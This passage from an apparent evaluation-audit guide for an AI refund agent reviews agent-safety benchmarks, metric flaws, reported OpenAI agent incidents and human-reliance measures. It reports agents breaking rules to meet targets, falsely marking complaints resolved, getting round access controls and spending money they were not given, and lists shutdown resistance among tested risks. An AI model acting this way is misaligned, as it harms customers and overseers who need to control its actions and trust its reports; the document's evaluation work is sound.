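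Every scenario has two versions. The mandated version tells the agent to make sure it reaches the target, while the incentivised version only mentions that the target matters. Four language models judged each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. (Models did not judge their own runs.)

Across 12 models, the violation rate ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25 per cent. Some models broke the rules without explicit orders. Grok 4.20 did so in 56.4 per cent of the incentivised runs, and GPT-5.5 broke them slightly more often in the incentivised version than in the mandated one.

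Small changes in the setting greatly affected how often agents committed violations. Agents that checked data for a journal submission committed them in 66.7 per cent of runs, compared with 4.5 per cent for nearly the same work on a grant application. Newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four, most clearly from Grok 4.1 to 4.20 and from GPT-5.1 to 5.5.

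Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test that cannot estimate how often violations happen in real use. The scenarios are artificial, all the agents used the same scaffold, and no person verified the judges' scores. Claude had no violations in 40 scenarios, but the 95 per cent interval for its true violation rate still extends to 8.8 per cent. The upper end of that interval after n tests without a failure is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so even 100 staged frauds without a payout would be compatible with a true rate of 3.6 per cent.

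The shop could run the same tickets with and without an instruction to close 95 per cent of them without staff help. If the agent marks unresolved complaints as resolved only when given the instruction, the target is causing the problem.

### How much damage a failure does

Each violation counts the same in a violation rate, whether it is a needless email or a $2,000 payment to a thief. Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 runs, at $5 per violation, and agent B does so in 2 of 1,000, at $2,000 per violation. B has the lower violation rate, but its violations cost $4,000 in total, compared with $50 for A.

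Average severity can also mislead. In ODCV-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick had a lower violation rate than GPT-5.5 (16.2 against 21.2 per cent) but a higher average severity (1.68 against 0.71). Llama's violations were not necessarily worse, because the average also includes minor lapses that the violation rate leaves out, and Llama had many of these. Even if all its violations had scored the maximum of 5, its other runs would have averaged about 1, whereas GPT-5.5's other runs must have averaged below 0.1. A plan should report how many runs fall at each level of severity, along with the worst case.

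An evaluator has to make something go wrong to see how an agent limits damage. For instance, the shop could have its payment tool send the money and then return a timeout error. A careful agent checks whether the payment went through or hands the case to staff, instead of paying again. The evaluator should record how much money the agent lost and whether the shop could get it back.

### Whether customers get equal treatment

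An agent can obey every written rule and still refuse some groups of customers more often than others. The benchmarks above do not measure this difference, and Li and colleagues do not include fairness among the ten risks in their taxonomy. They found no benchmark that systematically tests how judgements of safety vary across languages, cultures or legal systems.

The shop can test fairness with matched pairs. It takes 100 valid refund requests, writes each one in English and in Polish, and gives both versions to the agent. Suppose it gets these results:

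| | Polish version refunded | Polish version refused |
|---|---|---|
| English version refunded | 86 | 9 |
| English version refused | 1 | 4 |

The agent refunds 95 of the English requests and 87 of the Polish ones. It treats the two versions of a request differently in ten cases, nine of which favour English. An inconsistent agent would also treat some versions differently by chance, but those differences should favour each language about equally often. If the language made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2^10, or about 2 per cent.

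Comparing refund rates among real customers is less conclusive than testing matched pairs, because the groups may buy different goods and have different complaints. Matched pairs avoid this problem, but they test only the feature that the evaluator changes. Evaluators should specify which groups they will compare and include invalid requests, since an agent may also approve more of these for one group. They should also count cases that the agent passes to staff, because customers in one group might get refunds just as often but wait days longer.

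### Which risks the benchmarks cover

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and recorded which of ten risks each one was mainly designed to test. Some benchmarks count towards more than one risk.

| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main focus |
|---|---|
| Several agents colluding or spreading errors | 9 |
| Tampering with, or loss of, what an agent remembers | 7 |
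| Escape from human control, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| Leaks of private data | 6 |
| Hidden instructions | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks that a user requests | 4 |
| Breaking constraints to reach a goal | 4 |
| Harm to the physical world or to connected systems | 3 |
| Unsafe behaviour caused by poor robustness | 0 |

Even the rows with many benchmarks have gaps. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents run in simplified test environments with a fixed set of tools. The six memory benchmarks test only attacks, not failures that happen without an attacker. For example, when a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the early part with a summary. If the summary omits the instruction "confirm before paying", the agent may start paying without confirmation.

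Seven benchmarks include robustness, but none has it as its main focus. This is partly because the survey excluded tests that measure performance without measuring safety. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, studied how agents handle reworded requests and tool faults, but mostly measured task success. Evaluations still rarely test whether an agent that refuses a fraudulent request will refuse it again when it is reworded.

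Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refuses everything could get an excellent score. Only two, ODCV-Bench and ToolEmu, weight harm by severity. One researcher classified the benchmarks, and language models then flagged possible errors for review. No second person classified them independently, so some counts could change by one or two.

A company should not choose its tests by these totals. The nine benchmarks for groups of agents are irrelevant to a shop that uses one agent, and the shop's main risk, a customer who lies, has no row of its own.

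### Do safety benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, ODCV-Bench and InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions. The four rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

The AgentDojo scores deserve checking before anyone relies on that figure. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the attacker's instructions in every AgentDojo case but in none of the InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo results genuine because models ranked similarly across most of its work settings. However, a scoring error that swapped success and failure would produce the same consistency. Such an error is only a possibility, but correcting it would move Grok 4.20 from safest to least safe on AgentDojo, where it already ranks on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench,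 and would make the rankings agree much more.

A more detailed audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), does not depend on those scores. It ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, using the official code for each, to find out whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. The benchmarks were AgentHarm (19 models), InjecAgent (22), AgentDojo (only 5) and R-Judge (21). Unlike the others, R-Judge has the model read records of what other agents did and label each record safe or unsafe, rather than act itself.

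Eighteen models had results on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. The table shows four of them, with all scores arranged so that 1 is best. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model correctly labelled safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
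| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on this R-Judge measure. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. The model is small and produced valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items.

The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so their results need not agree, and Wang and colleagues do not conclude that any of them is invalid. It would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a general safety score.

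### How "always unsafe" scores 0.690

The audit also found a flaw in R-Judge's main metric, the F1 score for the label "unsafe", which combines precision and recall as it does for tool calls. Let π be the share of records that are really unsafe, and suppose a model labels every record unsafe without reading it. It finds all the unsafe records, so recall is 1. Of the records it labels unsafe, a share π really are, so precision is π. Putting these values into the formula for F1 gives:

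F1 = (2 × π × 1) ÷ (π + 1) = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π) = 1.054 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model o3-mini was the best at recognising harmless records but scored only 0.702.

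F1 has this flaw because it does not directly count correctly labelled harmless records. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly, so a model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The same check applies to any monitor a supplier offers for spotting bad runs. If 90 per cent of the supplier's test cases contain a violation, a monitor that always raises the alarm has an F1 of 0.95. An auditor should ask for the numbers of false alarms and missed violations.

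### What the audit leaves open

After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues also detected no relationship between any of the three widely used safety scores and success on customer-service tasks. With so few models, though, the study had a good chance of detecting only strong correlations, of about 0.62 or more.

The largest correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but not of safety in general. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and would include zero if two models without AgentHarm results turned out to be very safe.

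The researchers' early results show that small samples can mislead. They found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

Wang and colleagues call their whole analysis exploratory because they ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They also note that the knowledge tests they used for the adjustment do not measure planning or tool use, and that none of their comparison tests measures harm in real deployments. These limits do not affect the calculation for "always unsafe" because it is simple arithmetic.

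### What pre-release tests can miss

OpenAI's published incidents show some ways a developer's own checks can fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company had described 19 cases by mid-October 2026. In the cases she describes, agents got round access controls and spent money they had not been given. Several of these cases arose during training or testing rather than in use by customers.

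Some of these agents were doing ordinary work, such as looking up public data, and nobody had tried to trick them. Tests with malicious users or hidden instructions would not reproduce that situation. In one case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of its responses correct. Most incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. If a supplier reports no incidents at launch, that may only mean that nobody has found the problems yet.

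The number of published cases cannot serve as a failure rate because it has no denominator. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that disclosure is voluntary and that the industry has no common standard for it. OpenAI's list was also incomplete. In September, outside researchers found attacks that the company had not disclosed, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). An auditor who preferred suppliers with shorter lists would reward them for not disclosing incidents. Most developers of agent products publish no safety results.

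Some failures will appear only in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using a reasoning model to search users' responses for signs that something has gone wrong. The shop could do a simple version of this by reading every conversation in which a customer objects to what the agent did.

Tests can do damage if the agent can reach real systems. The shop should run its staged frauds on a copy of the payment system that isn't connected to real accounts or the open internet.

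### What earns a strong rating

A plan with strong coverage of safety names the risks in advance and has a test for each. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Risk | Test | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lie to get money | 100 staged frauds, some of them reworded and repeated | Share that succeed | Total and largest payout |
| Hidden instructions | 100 requests, with and without planted text | Attack success; completion with and without attack | What the attacker obtained |
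| Broken rules in ordinary work | All test refunds, checked against the policy | Completion under policy; violations in failed runs | Number of violations at each level |
| Pressure from targets | The same tickets with and without a target | Additional violations | Number at each level |
| Tool failures | A payment tool that pays and then reports an error | Share of cases paid twice | Money the shop cannot recover |
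| Unequal treatment | 100 matched pairs for each comparison | Pairs with different decisions, by direction | Valid refunds refused or delayed |

The plan also has to cover incidents after release. It should specify who watches for them, who can switch off the refund tool, and who informs the affected customers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep the information an investigator would need, and discusses how tool use and an agent's written reasoning can help explain what went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers a useful model for recording severity. It scores 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this.

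A spending limit reduces the money lost when a fault is noticed late. If the agent can pay 40 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, a fault that goes unnoticed for eight hours overnight could cost $32,000. A cap of $1,000 an hour would limit the loss to $8,000.

A plan gets a 2 for safety if it tests every risk it names, reports the frequency and severity of violations, and includes a procedure for incidents. It gets a 1 if it tests only some of the risks, reports a violation rate without severity, or has no procedure for incidents. It gets a 0 if its only evidence is a general statement that the underlying model is safe. The auditor should also check the list for missing risks, because a plan that names only one risk could otherwise get a 2 with a single test.

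## Human-centred factors

The refund agent affects the customers who deal with it and the employees who approve its proposals or take over when it gets stuck. Human-centred measures cover how both groups fare. An auditor can split these measures into six parts, because one instrument rarely covers more than one part.

| Part | Instrument | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Log of accepted and rejected proposals, some with planted errors; a trust questionnaire such as TrAAIT for the attitude behind it | Share of wrong proposals accepted and of right ones rejected |
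| Workload | NASA-TLX | Six ratings of how demanding the work is |
| Usability | System Usability Scale | One score from 0 to 100 |
| Hand-offs and oversight | Interventions sorted by type; a check of the agent's handover notes | Failures, necessary reviews, and facts lost on the way |
| Satisfaction | A short survey, repeated | Ratings and how they change |
| Effects on people who did not choose the agent | Abandonment rate; survey of everyone it served | Who gives up, and who gets a worse result |

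### Questionnaires for workload, usability and trust

For NASA-TLX, people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Each rating usually runs from 0 to 100, and a high performance rating means they think they did badly. The original method weights the six ratings by their importance to the task, but many researchers average them without weights.

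In an invented example, the shop's employees fill it in after a day of handling refunds themselves and again after a day of checking the agent's proposals.

| | Mental | Physical | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling refunds | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| Checking the agent | 60 | 5 | 70 | 45 | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The work has become more demanding, mostly because of time pressure and frustration. The shop might fix this by giving staff more time for each check, but it would not know that from the averages alone.

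The System Usability Scale consists of ten statements, alternately positive and negative, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The evaluator subtracts 1 from each rating of a positive statement, subtracts each rating of a negative statement from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5. Rating every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 gives a score of 75. The score is not a percentage, and neutral answers throughout give 50. The scale is better suited to a screen where staff approve refunds than to a chat window, where customers have little to operate.

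The TrAAIT trust questionnaire for clinicians has 20 items, takes about five minutes and covers the credibility of the information and the usefulness and reliability of the application. In the validation sample of 73 clinicians, trust explained 56 per cent of the variation in acceptance, meaning the willingness to adopt that clinicians reported in the same survey. The claim by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues that TrAAIT scores directly predict adoption is therefore too strong.

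The shop's customers are not clinicians, so the shop would need something like the 16-item scale for laypeople from *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025). It should also ask customers about small and large refunds separately, because trust can depend on the stakes. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 clinicians, 75 per cent trusted AI for stable ward patients but only 44 per cent for critically ill ones.

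### What a trust rating misses

Suppose an employee reviews 100 proposed refund decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| The agent's proposal | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

She lets 15 of the 20 errors through, so her over-reliance is 75 per cent. Her under-reliance, the share of correct proposals she rejects, is 5 ÷ 80, or about 6 per cent. Of the 90 proposals she accepts, 83 per cent are correct, which is hardly better than the 80 per cent the shop would get with no check.

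If the shop asked an employee how much she trusts the agent, she might answer 4 out of 5, a sensible rating for an agent that is right four times in five. A colleague who accepts the same 75 right proposals as she does, but only 3 wrong ones (15 per cent of the agent's errors), might also answer 4. A trust rating measures an employee's attitude to the agent as a whole, so it doesn't show the shop whether its employees can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

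The earlier calculation of agent Y's savings assumed that staff catch half of its failures. If they catch only a quarter, as this employee does, the shop saves about 60 cents per refund instead of $1.05.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, measured how closely people's stated trust matches their behaviour. They gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor or wait. The participants then read advice from an AI model and chose again. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, scores on the new trust scale had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the advice, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation. The correlation for the most widely used general questionnaire on trust in automation was 0.24. The researchers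 counted every switch towards the advice as reliance, whether or not the advice was right, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that people relied on the advice appropriately.

Trust was also almost unrelated to the four NASA-TLX workload ratings in the study, with correlations between 0.00 and −0.14, so a plan that measures trust still has to measure workload separately.

### Misled, or wrong anyway?

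The 75 per cent figure does not show whether the employee accepted a wrong proposal because the agent misled her or because she would have made the same mistake herself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI. In 20 of them, participants made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

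In a version of the example with this extra step, each request has two possible outcomes, refund or refusal.

| Her first decision | The agent's proposal | Cases | Cases in which she ends with the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use only the cases of disagreement:

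- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and a right proposal in which the person switches to the proposal. Here it is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and a wrong proposal in which the person keeps her own answer. Here it is 5 ÷ 12, or 42 per cent.

Of the 15 errors that get through, she made 7 because of the agent's proposals and would have made the other 8 without them. Her final decisions are right in 80 cases, down from 82 for her first decisions. In this example, the shop would do slightly better if she never saw the agent's proposals.

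The extra step of deciding first can make staff look more careful than they are at work. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing (making users think before they can accept advice) among the methods that improved reliance, and deciding first probably has a similar effect. The shop can use the two-step test to find out why errors get through, but to measure how many do, it should plant errors in the normal workflow, where staff see the proposal at once.

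Suppliers sometimes offer an agent's explanations as a safeguard. The review found that explanations based on examples or on the features behind a decision had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, and some experiments found that explanations increased over-reliance. An auditor should ask how often users catch the agent's errors when the explanations are on screen.

### Stricter checking and better checking

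If the manager tells the employee to be stricter, she will catch more errors but also reject more good proposals. CHAI cites work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) that treats oversight as a signal detection problem, which separates a reviewer's ability to spot errors from her readiness to reject. The usual measure of ability is:

d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

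The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong proposals at the same rate has a d′ of 0, because her decisions do not distinguish between them.

The employee rejects 25 per cent of the wrong proposals and 6.25 per cent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of −0.67 + 1.53, or 0.86. If she rejects 10 of the 20 wrong proposals and 16 of the 80 right ones after the manager's warning, her d′ becomes 0 + 0.84, or 0.84. She then catches twice as many errors but is no better at telling wrong proposals from right ones, and 11 more customers have to wait for a refund that the agent had got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. To raise d′, the shop would have to give her better information, such as the order record next to the proposal.

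### Proposals that are partly right

Recording only whether a user accepts or rejects a proposal is too coarse when the proposal has several parts. An employee might approve the amount, rewrite the apology and overlook a wrong delivery date. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older measures fail for language models for this reason and because people work with the models over several turns. It proposes measuring how much of a draft users change, whether they check the sources, and how often they accept errors planted by the researcher.

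CHAI cites a 2025 study by Small and colleagues in which resident doctors revised summaries of hospital stays to a set standard. They changed 31.5 per cent of the text in drafts from a language model and 44.8 per cent in drafts by physicians. Less editing suggests less work, but these percentages don't include the time spent reading the draft and comparing it with the patient's record. Without a fixed standard, the percentage edited could also fall because reviewers had stopped checking the drafts.

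Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better agents make these tests more necessary, even though there are fewer errors to miss, because the remaining errors look more convincing. They do not measure this effect. Tests are also needed because real errors are rare. If an agent is wrong once in 100 proposals, an employee who checks 30 a day will encounter an error about every three days. The shop would need months to learn from real errors whether she notices them, so it has to plant some.

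### When a person steps in

Many plans report how often a person has to intervene, with a low figure as the goal. CHAI divides interventions into three kinds and recommends that evaluators report them separately:

- **Required review:** policy demands a person's approval, for example for refunds above $100.
- **Appropriate escalation:** the agent hands over a case because it is risky or unclear.
- **Rescue after failure:** a person has to repair or finish a case that the agent should have managed.

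Only a rescue counts against the agent. Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 requests. Ten of these require approval, and another 12 look suspicious enough that a person should decide.

| | Needed | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Appropriate escalation | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Rescue after failure | – | 4 | 5 |
| All interventions | – | 25 | 10 |

Agent Q skipped six approvals and decided 11 suspicious cases alone, and staff had to rescue it more often than agent P. Yet its intervention rate is 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for agent P, so a supplier could advertise it as the more autonomous of the two. CHAI's three categories cover only interventions that took place. The "Needed" column reveals the problem with agent Q, so the test must include cases for which the shop has decided in advance who should act.

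A high rate of referrals to staff isn't a sign of safety either. If an agent sends every second request to staff, they may start approving requests without reading them, which the shop would see as a rise in over-reliance.

The quality of a hand-off needs a separate check. In the τ-bench run described earlier, GPT-5 handed over an airline customer with a note that wrongly described her as a Gold member, and a count of escalations would not have revealed the error. The shop can compare a sample of notes with customer records, count how often staff ask for information the customer already gave the agent, and time how long each case takes after the hand-off.

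### Satisfaction, and customers who had no choice

CHAI recommends measuring satisfaction repeatedly, because ratings shift as people get used to a new service. It gives no pass mark, and notes that the review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues contains no support for a target such as 80 per cent satisfied.

A survey sent after each completed refund also leaves out anyone who gave up. Suppose 100 customers contact the agent, 25 leave before the end, and 60 of the other 75 are satisfied. The survey shows 80 per cent satisfaction, but only 60 of the 100 customers finished and were satisfied. For telephone agents, CHAI's call abandonment rate divides the number of abandoned calls by all incoming calls, and the shop can do the same with chats. CHAI lists no benchmark for this measure and warns that the source cited for thresholds of 5 and 8 per cent doesn't contain them, so the only sensible comparison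 is with the abandonment rate of the shop's own staff.

Abandonment is especially important to measure among people who never chose the agent. A customer with a broken kettle can't easily take the refund request to another shop, so her continued use of the agent doesn't mean that she likes it. The plan should record how many customers ask for a person, how many reach one and how long they wait. Some affected people never talk to the agent, such as a courier it wrongly blames for the damage. Only complaints and staff reports will reveal these cases.

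### What happened when people replaced the simulated customer

Most tests of customer-service agents use a language model as the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated and human users. Two studies from 2026 have since done so with τ-bench tasks, and they are also among the larger studies of people using agents.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people, mostly English speakers in the US. Each received a customer's goal, such as booking a one-way flight, and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models in the customer's role.

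The agent succeeded on 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. These models tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. Among people's messages, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 per cent and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained for role-play or to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following their instructions.

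For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers had grouped tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent by design.

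With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2 per cent, close to the simulated average, but the results for individual levels were less close. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks that it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks that it had completed three times in five. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across the six levels, because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others.

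Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that fails a task five times out of five will sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt, even with the same simulated customer, so choosing tasks because agents failed them makes the tasks look harder than they are. This doesn't explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks.

The study also found that the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4 per cent of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that an overall average would hide. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the latter group had only 22 people. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared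 with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 per cent of those with people, where the user was usually at fault. A shop that tested only with simulated customers might correct the agent's tool calls when it should help the agent cope with vague or mistaken messages. However, the human participants were following written instructions about somebody else's order. Real customers know what they bought and care about the money, so they may make fewer such mistakes and get angrier.

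That limit applies to both studies. Each also used one main agent and a benchmark with known faults, so the size of the gap may differ for another agent. In both studies, people played customers, and neither tested employees who supervise an agent. Experiments on AI advice are only a partial guide to those employees, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices.

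### Language models as judges of the experience

Zhou and colleagues also had people rate their conversations with the agent and compared these ratings with those of language models. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18 per cent. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for whether they would want to use the agent again, but rated task completion slightly lower.

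The benchmark's pass or fail result was no better a guide to people's experience. Users rated 71 per cent of the runs it marked as failures as successful, and 33 per cent of the runs it marked as passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from faulty answer keys. But customers also can't see the shop's database, so they may leave satisfied because they believe the agent made a refund when it didn't. The shop therefore needs both the database check and the customer's opinion.

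Better prompts might make simulated users more realistic, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5 mini based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change, telling simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some groups.

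### When a substitute earns a rating

A simulated user or LLM judge can earn a 1 for human-centred factors if the plan compares it with real people on a sample of the same tasks, those people resemble the agent's future users, and the plan uses it only for the property that the comparison covered. As a workable form of this, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

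The substitute receives a 0 without such a comparison. Examples include the empathy score in Anthropic's refund test and any test in which one model both plays the customer and grades the result. These tests may still count towards task completion.

No substitute earns a 2, and for workload, trust and reliance a substitute always earns a 0. A language model that plays a tired employee does not get tired, and if it accepts a wrong refund, that does not show how often the shop's staff would accept one.

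### A minimum design

The shop needs one study of its staff and one of its customers. There is no accepted standard for the size or length of either study, so the figures below are a reasonable starting point.

| | Staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 employees who will approve the agent's refunds | 400 customers with real requests |
| Comparison condition | The same employees handle similar requests without the agent, and half of them start that way | 200 of the customers, chosen at random, go straight to staff |
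| Measures | Wrong proposals accepted, right ones rejected, minutes per case, NASA-TLX, System Usability Scale | Abandonment, requests for a person, correct refunds, satisfaction of everyone who started |
| Duration | Eight weeks, with questionnaires in weeks 1, 4 and 8 | Eight weeks, with a second survey after the money should have arrived |

With 200 customers in each group, the shop has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in abandonment from 10 to 20 per cent. It would need nearly 700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Neither sample is large enough to compare many kinds of customer, so the shop should choose the one or two kinds it is most worried about and recruit more of them.

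For the staff study, the number of employees matters more than the number of proposals, just as the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. Suppose each of the 12 employees sees 20 planted errors, and the share they miss has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between employees. The 95 per cent interval for the average is then about 13 points either way, even though the shop has 240 results. With three employees, it would be about 50 points either way, so a very small shop should report each person's result and not rely on the average.

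Eight weeks gives the novelty some time to wear off and lets staff form habits. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have seldom tracked reliance over time, so it is uncertain when it settles. The shop should spread the planted errors over the whole period, since employees who see an error in one of every five proposals will probably check more carefully than those who see one in fifty. It should tell staff beforehand that some proposals will be deliberately wrong, and block those payments before any money leaves.

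A plan gets a 2 for human-centred factors if it involves real users, measures their behaviour as well as their opinions, and compares the results with work done without the agent. It gets a 1 if it only surveys real users, or if it uses a substitute that meets the three conditions. The auditor should record which of the six parts the plan leaves out, because a plan could get a 2 for a thorough study of customers without checking whether employees catch the agent's mistakes.

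## Carrying out the audit from start to finish

An audit starts from a decision, rates the evaluation plan behind it and ends with a list of tests still to run. The auditor should choose the exclusions and the formula for the total before rating the plan, and record both with a date, because anyone who has already seen the ratings can pick whichever exclusions or formula make the plan look best.

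1. State the decision and what the agent may do without a person.
2. Choose the dimensions, the rating that each one needs and the rule for combining the ratings.
3. Gather the evidence in one folder.
4. Have two people rate the plan separately, then settle their differences.
5. Combine the ratings.
6. Close the gaps, weighing the risk of each one against the cost of a test.

The worked audit below follows an invented plan for the shop's refund agent.

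### The decision and the agent's autonomy

The auditor needs a specific decision to work from, because "Is the agent good enough?" is too vague to audit. The shop might decide that, from 1 March, version 2.3 of the agent will pay refunds of up to $100 without approval to any customer who writes in, and that staff will approve anything larger. The auditor then knows which version the evidence must be about, whom a mistake could affect and how much money the shop could lose on one wrong payment.

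The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. The last two columns of the table apply them to refunds.

| Level | The refund agent at this level | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Staff approve every action | Whether staff catch wrong proposals |
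| Agent and human collaborate | The agent asks before each payment, and staff can take over at any time | Whether staff catch errors and hand-offs work |
| Agent operates, human approves | The agent pays up to $100 and asks above that | Fraud, repeated runs, and whether the agent asks when it should |
| Agent operates, human observes | The agent pays everything, and staff read the logs later | The same, plus how fast staff notice a fault and recover the money |

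The shop's agent is at the "agent operates, human approves" level. If the evidence is weak, the shop can move it to a more cautious level, which may be quicker than running another test.

### Choosing the dimensions

The auditor starts with all nine dimensions and asks for a written reason before removing any. For example, a company whose agent sorts old log files overnight, with no users, can reasonably drop human-centred factors. All nine apply to the refund agent, but they don't all need the same depth. The shop decides it needs a 2 for everything except latency and running cost. A 1 is enough for those because customers are used to waiting a day for a refund and tokens are a small part of the expense.

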